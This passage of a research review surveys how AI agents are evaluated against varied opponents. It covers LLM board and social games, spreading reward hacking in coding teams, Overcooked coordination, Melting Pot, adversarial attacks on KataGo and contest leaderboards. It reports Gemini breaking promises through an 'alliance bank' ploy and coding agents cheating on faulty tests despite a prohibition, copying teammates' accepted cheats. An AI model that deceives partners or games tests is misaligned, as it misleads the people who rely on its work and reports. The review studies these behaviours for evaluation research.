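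In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as non-binding. Shi and colleagues found payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points between the models in a group. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, although the agents saw every outcome and rated their trust in each other after each round. Letting the minority model speak last, after hearing everyone else, didn't narrow the gaps. Testing only groups of copies of the same model would not have revealed these losses.

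### Betrayal among rivals, rotation among copies

So Long Sucker is a four-player board game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players place coloured chips on piles and capture a pile by matching the chip on top. A player who runs out of chips needs help from another player to stay in the game. Only the last survivor wins, so every alliance must eventually end.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 162 games from January 2026. In 146 of them, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played each other. The other 16 had four copies of Gemini. Its main result is that the most frequent winner changed with the length of the game. GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games, with three chips per player, and 10% of the long games, with seven. Gemini's win rate rose from 9% to 90%.

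The more detailed results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* show that these figures combine two changes, one in game length and one in communication. The models could send messages in the long games but not in the short games used for these figures.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
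| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In silent play, the winner changed from GPT-OSS to Gemini as the games got longer. When the models could exchange messages, Gemini was already slightly ahead in the short games, so game length changed only the size of its lead. Allowing messages in the short games cut GPT-OSS's share of wins by half.

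The percentages are consistent with 43 games in each of the short conditions and only ten in each of the long ones. Nine wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate between about 60% and 98%. Gemini's rise in silent play, from four wins in 43 games to seven in ten, is still too large to plausibly be luck. But the difference between its win rates of 70% in silent play and 90% with talking could easily be luck.

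One of Gemini's winning tactics against other models was what it called an "alliance bank". It offered to hold its allies' chips, promised to return them later and then declared the bank closed. The phrase appeared 23 times in games against other models but never in the 16 games Gemini played against copies of itself. In those games, it proposed a fair rotation in which the players took turns. Mentions of rotation rose from 12 against other models to 377 against copies.

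The article concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects reciprocity and exploits when it detects weakness. Its figures are consistent with that, but they are counts of phrases, not of broken promises. Copies of one model may also repeat each other's wording, so one proposal could lead to dozens of mentions. The copies' roughly equal win rates are not evidence of fairness, because four identical players would each win about a quarter of games however ruthlessly they played.

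The follow-up, also called *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, put members of the public against three models at a time. The humans won 88.4% of 605 completed games. Gemini 3 Flash, which had won 70% of the long silent games against other models, won 3.7% against people. The article attributes the humans' success partly to the models attacking each other, since 86% of the models' captures targeted another model. Random targeting at a full table would already give 67%, because two of each model's three opponents were models.

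The follow-up also concludes that mixed teams of models are harder to beat than teams made up of copies of one model. The evidence is mainly one mixed team, against which humans won 60% of only five games. Humans won 87.6% of 226 games against another mixed team, about the same as the 88% of 25 games they won against three copies of Gemini 3 Flash.

### Opponents that a model expects to act alike

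Gemini's rotations raise the question of whether models favour their own copies or any opponent likely to choose as they do. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) tested these two possibilities separately, across seven models and over 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Cooperation depended on the expected match between the choices, and the opponent's identity had no further effect.

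The prisoner's dilemma shows why the match might matter. Suppose that the opponent makes the same choice as the model with probability $q$. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating earns $3q$ on average, and defecting earns $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$. Cooperating is therefore better when

$$q>\frac57\approx 71\%$$

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because the model's choice in a single round doesn't cause the opponent's. A model's cooperation can depend on what it is told about the other players, so models may cooperate more when each is told it is playing its own copy than in the same test with the opponent hidden. The So Long Sucker trial didn't check whether Gemini had worked out who its opponents were.

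Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. Using five to ten test scenarios, they could predict, on average, about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios. Such predictions are useful as an early warning, but relying on them to deploy an agent in a market would be risky.

### Populations of strategies written by models

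Experiments with live models rarely have more than a handful of players, because every move requires a query. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) instead asked models to write complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Like Axelrod's programs, these strategies can then play each other without further queries to a model. The format of the prompt affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better, so the fragility described in the previous section can persist when models write their strategies as code.

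In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method to large groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, and each attitude was worded in four ways (the collective one as "altruistic" or "prosocial", for example). They generated 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216.

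The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it to a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that shrinks if too many of them take too much. The programs couldn't communicate or identify each other. They saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

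To find out which mixtures last, the researchers simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and attitude. After the assistants had played, each user compared payoffs with another user picked at random and sometimes switched to that user's model and attitude. The standard form of this rule gives the probability that user $i$ copies user $j$ as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

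where $\pi$ is a user's payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly users respond to a difference. Willis and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. If two users earned the same, the chance of copying is 50%, and if the other user earned 0.2 more, it is 55%. The preference for success is mild in any single comparison but accumulates over many generations.

In larger groups, the selfish attitude came to dominate and the total payoff ended up low. In the public goods game, for example, a player gains more by not contributing as the group grows. A player who contributes a point gets $2/n$ of it back from the doubled pot, where $n$ is the number of players, so keeping the point gains $1-2/n$, which is 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Punishment is also less effective in a large group, because a program that punishes free-riders by no longer contributing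 hurts the cooperators just as much.

Willis and colleagues present this as an illustration of where imitation leads, not as a forecast. Real users might care about reputation, or a platform might punish free-riding, and the simulation includes neither. The attitudes also came from the prompts, so the result doesn't show that the models are selfish by default. It does show why a test on a small group can be misleading even when the game and the model-written programs stay the same.

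### Cheating that spreads through a team

In the simulation, users switched strategies because another user earned more. Language models can also change what they are willing to do after seeing another agent's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems. One of the visible tests in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tricks for passing the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The agents worked in teams rather than competing, but as in the poker experiment, the model and the task stayed fixed while the other agents' behaviour changed.

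Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' code from the previous round, along with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teammates may cheat on the same problems because those problems are more tempting, without influencing each other. Vaid controlled for this by planting the records and using the same problems in every condition. When the record included one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

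The starting rate of 44% depended on the environment as well as the teammates. It is far above the 7% for agents working alone, largely because the team instructions included the statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that statement with no teammate's work in view, compared with four of 68 who did not read it.

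The label on a cheat affected how often agents copied it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. But rejecting a cheat does not always stop other agents from copying it if it stays in the shared record, because they can still see a method that passes the test. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

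Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over much more in a different experiment, in which agents went straight on to a second problem in the same conversation.

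Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models resist bad examples in general. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in another setting in 2026, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's evidence also comes from one kind of programming task, and most of the first cheats were planted. Still, the comparison between working alone and working with a visible cheat is strong evidence that other agents can change a model's behavior as well as its score. In a competition where entrants can read each other's accepted submissions, one cheater could change how the rest behave.

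### Choosing a model for an unknown opponent

A company with access to several models could try to pick the right one for each opponent. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They first played the models against each other in five games, with 300 single-round runs of each pairing.

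No model came first in every game. Llama 3.3 70B did best in a game where two firms decide how much to produce, but it was second from last in chicken, where each player chooses to dare or swerve and two daring players crash. The smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, came first in both chicken and a sealed-bid auction. It never dared in chicken, while the 8-billion-parameter version dared 96% of the time and came last. The ranking in chicken depends on the opponents, since daring would earn the most if they all always swerved.

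Mammadli and colleagues then tested automatic selectors, which choose a model each round without knowing who the opponent is. They scored the selectors from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to payoff and low running cost. Thompson sampling scored highest. This simple statistical method keeps an estimate of each model's performance, draws a random value from each estimate and picks the model with the highest draw. More elaborate selectors did worse, including one that asked a language model to reflect on past rounds.

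In the production game, however, Thompson sampling scored only 47.7, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.6 when it played every round. Choosing the best model for each opponent in advance scored 80.7, so knowing the opponent could raise the score, but Thompson sampling didn't achieve that gain. This is partly because a selector has to use poor models in some rounds to learn that they are poor. Mammadli and colleagues warn that scores from their different experiments aren't comparable, because the pool of opponents differs.

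### How many opponents a test needs

Repeating a match removes luck, but it doesn't show how a model would do against someone else. The statistical test that Mammadli and colleagues use makes this precise. To compare two models, A and B, let both play $K$ matches against each of $M$ opponents. The smallest average difference that the test can reliably detect is about

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{M}}$$

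The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies between matches against the same opponent. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between A and B varies from one opponent to another. Playing more matches reduces the effect of the first two terms, but only adding opponents reduces the effect of the third.

Suppose that A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 10 points across opponents. With eight opponents, the test can't reliably detect an average lead of less than about 10 points, however many matches the models play. Detecting a 5-point lead takes 32 opponents. In the experiments by Mammadli and colleagues, the share of detectable differences levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing, and some comparisons remained unresolved even with 300. The formula treats the opponents as a sample from a larger population. If a buyer's agent will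 only ever meet those eight opponents, the buyer doesn't need to generalise beyond them and can detect smaller leads just by running more matches.

In games with more than two players, the combination of opponents can matter as well as each individual opponent. Six models can fill six seats in 462 ways, ignoring seating order. Rong and colleagues tested seven of these, six in which one model filled every seat and one with all six models. GPT-5.4's 30.8% is its win rate against one combination of opponents. A second GPT-5.4 at the table might win hands mostly from Gemini or mostly from the first GPT-5.4. Shi and colleagues tested a much larger share of the possible combinations, 15 of the 21 ways three models can fill five seats, leaving out only the groups with all three models.

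Replacing one player at a time while keeping everything else the same would help to identify causes. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the replacement is responsible, but the reason could be the new player's skill, style or messages. Researchers could test these separately by using a program that reproduces only one of them, such as a poker program that raises as often as GPT-5.4 but ignores its cards.

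## Trained game agents facing unfamiliar opponents

The language models in these experiments were already trained, so researchers could choose their opponents but not their training. With game-playing agents, researchers can also decide exactly which players an agent meets in training, then test it with held-out opponents, which it has never met. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they play a game many times and become more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Much of this work predates 2025, but later studies have confirmed the basic finding that an agent that plays very well with its training partners can play poorly with anyone else.

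Many of these agents train in self-play, by practising with copies of themselves. In a cooperative game, the goal of self-play is to find the strategy $\pi$ with the highest $S(\pi,\pi)$, the score it gets when paired with its own copy. The relevant score in use is the average of $S(\pi,\rho)$ over the partners $\rho$ that the agent will meet. These scores can differ widely because an agent learns only from the situations that occur in training, and its partners help determine which ones occur.

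### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Both earn the same reward. The researchers trained agents through self-play in five kitchens, then paired them with a "human proxy", a program that imitates recorded human play.

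The agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker cook. To measure how well a partner could do with the proxy, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with it. The self-play agents did far worse than that agent. An agent trained with a separate imitation of human play came closer to its performance.

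The self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup there while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. Two copies with the same habit rarely block each other, so training gave the agents little practice in making room.

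With 60 real people, the pattern was the same but weaker. The agent trained on human data scored higher than the best self-play method in three kitchens and about the same in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the proxy couldn't do.

They also argue that competition is more forgiving, because a well-prepared agent gains when its opponent makes an unexpected mistake in a zero-sum game, whereas a partner's mistake hurts both players. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, add that competitive self-play keeps producing new situations, because each copy of the agent gains by exploiting the other. In a cooperative game, once two copies have settled on a convention that works, neither gains by trying a different one alone.

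### Varied partners and varied kitchens

The obvious remedy is to train with more kinds of partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent with all the saved versions as partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The separate runs produced partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions were less skilled. The table shows the average number of soups that the new agent and a held-out partner delivered per game.

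| Held-out partner | Fully and partly trained partners in training | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with less skilled partners more than doubled the agent's score with the human proxy. The last row is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the agent in the first column had already practised with untrained partners much like the ones in that row. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play also scored higher than both self-play and training with imitations of human play.

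Other ways of adding variety have also worked. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in one kitchen, 25 people scored an average of 2.08 with a self-play agent, 3.68 with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions, and 3.25 with an expert human.

But partners with different levels of skill can still all leave the same job undone. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with specialised partners, some of which only filled the pot while others only plated and served. Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play concentrated on plating and did little when their partner was already doing it. With a partner that plated and served but never fetched onions, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while an agent trained on partners with more varied roles put in about five. With a partner that filled the pot but didn't start it, the self-play agent fetched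 about 22 dishes per game and served nothing.

Researchers can also vary the environment. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues tested this by generating a vast number of kitchens and training an agent across them in self-play, with itself as its only partner. It cooperated better with people than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen did. In a simpler grid game, agents trained with varied partners failed when the goals moved slightly.

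In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with both varied partners and varied environments. In a foraging game where both players must reach the same goal, agents trained with varied environments alone earned about half as much as agents trained with both when the partner and the goal locations were new. In 100 new Overcooked kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed. When 73 people played with the agents in two of the original kitchens, the agents trained with both kinds of variety scored highest, although most of the others had trained in exactly those kitchens.

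The combined method also learned to predict what would happen next in the game. Performance dropped when the researchers removed this component, so the variety can't account for all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is limited by the range of partners and kitchens in its training. The best method can also depend on the kitchen. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a new method performed best in most layouts, but a simpler one trained on a population of partners performed best in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can complete a dish alone.

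### The Melting Pot protocol

Overcooked is one game in which the players share a goal. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set up a common test for many games, including competitive ones and social dilemmas. They give the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to work in both cases, alongside drivers they have never met. The test has five steps:

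1. Choose a physical environment, which Melting Pot calls a substrate. It includes the map, the objects and the rules, but no agents.
2. Let the developer train a group of agents there, by any method and for as long as they like. These are the focal agents, the ones under test.
3. Separately train a background population that the focal agents never meet. In a game about keeping a river clean, for example, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning.
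4. Fill some places in the game with focal agents and the rest with background agents. The focal agents are the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests. A further test fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does.
5. Average the rewards of the focal agents only, and rescale the result.

The rescaled score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}$$

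where $R$ is the focal agents' average reward, and $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the rewards of the worst and best agents tried in the same scenario. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", which has trained directly on the test scenario. The first version had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded it to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles.

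In the first version, Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, each in a selfish form that maximised an agent's own reward and a prosocial form that maximised the group's. In two games that reward coordination (Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky), the prosocial forms of two of the algorithms matched the selfish forms in training but scored closer to random in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so background agents that defected could exploit them.

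Selfish training was not always better. In the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. In the second version, prosocial agents were also among the best in Stag Hunt, where two of them had done badly the year before. Both the algorithms and the scenarios had changed between versions, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The algorithm that came last overall in 2021 came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a component they had added that rescales rewards during training.

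Specialisation within a group can also hide the weaknesses of individual agents. In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm produced agents that did well in training and in most tests but badly when copies of a single agent filled every player position. Some of the agents had learned jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

Rescaled scores can also mislead. If a random agent earns −100 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that earns 0 gets a rescaled score of 0.91, which looks nearly perfect. A similar problem arose in a coin-collecting game, where the trained agents' scores looked strong although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

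### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Most of Melting Pot's background agents were not built to defeat the agents under test. A harder test is to freeze an agent and train an opponent specifically against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play. Go seemed a good place to look for robust agents, because idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit.

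The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its first successful strategy was to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this, a new attacker exploited another weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

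KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits, or roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

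The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. This is another case of cyclic dominance. In an ordinary tournament, the attacker would look like a poor player with one very strange result.

Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though a player this weak should hardly ever beat either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games. Playing without computer help, he used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

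### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a repaired network, even when that network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against repaired networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

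Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks with this repair and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

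| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or replacement's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Sacrifice of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
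| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. The separate attacker in the table almost stopped winning when its victim searched more, and no attack on a repaired KataGo matched the original 97.3% at 4,096 visits. But the program that had been through nine rounds could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds and still lose to a new version of the same trick. Humans find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but the program seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general rule.

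The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises against only one opponent, which reasons the same way it does, may explore less. Their experiments don't separate the effect of self-play from that of deep neural networks, because every program they tested used both.

More recent work uses purpose-trained opponents as a standard measurement. *GARIP* (2026) freezes an agent, trains a fresh opponent against it and uses the opponent's win rate to measure the agent's weakness. It tested a modified form of self-play on four board games and found that the modification made agents harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play goes in cycles. In a game without cycles, agents trained by ordinary self-play were already the hardest to exploit, and the fresh opponent won only 25% of the time.

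### How far this carries to language models

Language models don't usually train on the contest they enter. They learn from text by many people, so they are less likely than an Overcooked agent to know only one convention. They can also read a description of an unfamiliar partner and adjust, which KataGo can't do. The narrowest kind of overfitting, to a particular training partner, is therefore a smaller concern for them unless a developer trains them on the game.

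Developers can still overfit to opponents by hand, by rewriting an agent's prompts and tools until it beats a fixed set of rivals. A 2022 contest in which agents played a survival game shows how this might look. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew more than 1,600 submissions, some of them hand-written scripts. Entrants could test their teams against built-in opponents before facing each other. Some teams ranked high against the built-in opponents but lost their advantage against other entrants, and the organisers attribute this to overfitting. They give no figures, and the other entrants may have been better than the built-in teams.

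The Go results apply more directly to language models. KataGo's attacker needed only a fixed program and the ability to query it, and anyone who can buy access to a language model is in much the same position. An opponent in a negotiation can also write almost anything, while a Go player can only make legal moves. This should make language models harder to protect, although their weaknesses may not resemble KataGo's.

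There is some evidence that training against adaptive opponents works better for language models too. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Models trained against attackers that kept learning did better on held-out tests than models trained against frozen attackers. Similarly, the Go studies found that fixed attacks were easy to defend against, but programs with those defenses were still vulnerable to new attacks.

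### What a held-out opponent can establish

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the value of the game, the result that perfect play guarantees:

$$E(\pi)=\max_{\rho}\,u(\rho,\pi)-v$$

Here $u(\rho,\pi)$ is opponent $\rho$'s score against agent $\pi$, and $v$ is the value of the game. Nobody can try every opponent in a game as large as Go, but each opponent tried gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the players share the two colours equally, $v$ is 0.5. An attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo then shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473.

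A failed attack does not set an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against the repaired KataGo, but further training produced an attacker that won almost half its games. A failure is more reassuring after a long search than after a short one, so it is useful to know how much computation the search used.

In cooperative games, an agent's score needs to be compared with what is possible with the same partner, since even the best agent may score badly with a hopeless one. The agent that Carroll and colleagues trained directly with the proxy provides an estimate of this, as do Melting Pot's exploiters when they succeed. In several Melting Pot scenarios, however, the exploiter did no better than a random agent, so its score was not a useful estimate.

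Evaluators also have to choose the held-out partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitations of human players in Overcooked don't cover the full range of human play, so testing with them can't establish which training method works best with people. In some of their tests, Zhang and colleagues paired each agent with partners trained by the same method, so each method faced different partners. Their study with people avoids this problem, but the 73 participants all came from one online recruitment platform and played in only two kitchens.

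Opponents held out for testing can also end up in training. Melting Pot's background agents are public, so the test relies on researchers not training against them. KataGo's developers added positions from newly published attacks to its training, and each addition made the program stronger and the old attacks less useful as a test.

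## Public contests and game leaderboards for language models

Melting Pot's designers chose the background agents that every entrant would face. In an open contest, the entrants are each other's opponents, so the organisers set the rules but have much less control over the opponent population. But they can test more agents, and more kinds of agent, than one research group could build.

### Different rankings in different games

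The MindGames contest at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, which *MINDGAMES* describes, drew 944 agents from 76 teams. They played four text-based games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever commits more units to a field wins it.
- In a three-player version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, players chat before each of five rounds, then choose separately for each opponent whether to cooperate.
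- In Codenames, two teams of two compete to identify their words on a shared board. One player on each team gives one-word clues and the other guesses.
- In Secret Mafia, two of the six players are secretly mafia, and the others try to identify them and vote them out.

For three months, teams could watch their agents play, revise them and enter them again. The organisers then froze the qualifying agents, reset the ratings and ran a final stage. One division admitted only open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Five of its entries played all the games except Secret Mafia. The table gives their final-stage ranks, with win rates in brackets. The ranks come from TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating.

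| Entry | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 1st (86.7%) | 1st (97.9%) | 3rd (56.5%) |
| STARS | 2nd (61.9%) | 3rd (17.8%) | 5th (40.6%) |
| RLGaming | 3rd (48.1%) | 4th (1.9%) | 1st (58.0%) |
| Corleone | 4th (39.9%) | 2nd (47.5%) | 2nd (51.1%) |
| Odyssean | 5th (1.3%) | 5th (7.2%) | 4th (40.9%) |

The organisers don't report correlations between games, but these ranks give correlations of 0.7 between Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, 0.1 between the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and −0.1 between Blotto and Codenames. With only five entries, even a correlation of 0.7 could easily be chance. The way the games ended better supports the organisers' conclusion that live leaderboards don't measure one stable quality across games.

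In Codenames, a clue that gives away a word on the board ends the game, and the player who gave it forfeits. This happened in 38.6% of games in the final stage. STARS forfeited 17 of its 69 games this way and In2AI only four, which helps explain why STARS came last. Other players' illegal clues ended another 34 of In2AI's games. The Codenames ranking therefore depends on both strategy and obeying the rules, as *MINDGAMES* acknowledges.

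In Blotto, errors heavily affected the lower places, although only 8.5% of games contained one and the top three entries never forfeited. Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games, mostly by failing to submit a valid move. Corleone won about 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of its games ended with the opponent forfeiting, so it won only about two of the 112 games in which neither player made a fatal error. Its 39.9% win rate came mostly from opponents that couldn't format their moves and is hardly any evidence of skill at Blotto.

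The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation. The scoring rule matters more in this game, since only the player with the highest total after five rounds wins. RLGaming reports that its trained agents tended to defect all the time, and its entry won 1.9% of its games. With three players, constant defection can lose narrowly even under this rule. Against two tit-for-tat players, an always-defector scores 10 in the first round and 2 in each of the other four, totaling 18. The tit-for-tat players earn 3 points per round from each other and finish with 19 each. Tit-for-tat can therefore win a three-player match, although it can never win a two-player one. The published results don't show whether RLGaming's agent lost in this way.

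Errors affected Secret Mafia most. The top entry in the small-model division made errors in four of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129 of those games. Many of these errors did little harm, but 61 of the games included a forfeit by another player. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' failures. It proposes that any live contest treat it as a warning sign when more than about 30% of games have errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point.

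### A frozen set of opponents

The organisers also released a fixed reference set, so later agents can play entries from 2025 without waiting for another contest. It contains three agents for Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. All are high-ranked small-model entries with low error rates. A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule that balances opponents, seats and roles. Only the new agent's rating changes, so developers who test their agents a year apart can compare results.

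The schedule also prevents a problem seen in the contest's first stage, when some entrants raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online. But with 30 games of Blotto, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so an agent that wins 60% might be no better than its opponents. The Secret Mafia set has only four distinct opponents. *MINDGAMES* describes a rating against them as a local estimate and predicts that the reference ratings will drift away from those of any future live contest. Like Melting Pot's background agents, the reference agents are public, so developers can train against them.

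### Agent Island's ranking

In Agent Island, the elimination game, Murphy enters the models himself. His results cover 999 games and 49 models. Seven models, chosen at random, play each game with their names hidden. The players talk in private, and they also make a public pitch before every vote.

The rating method is the Plackett–Luce model, in which a player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of all players in the game. A model with a skill of 5.64 would win 48% of games against six opponents with a skill of 1 each, but 24% against six with a skill of 3 each. If all seven players were equally good, each would win 14%.

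| Model | Estimated skill | 95% interval | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 68 of 152 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 77 of 249 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 69 of 249 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 68 of 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 58 of 268 |

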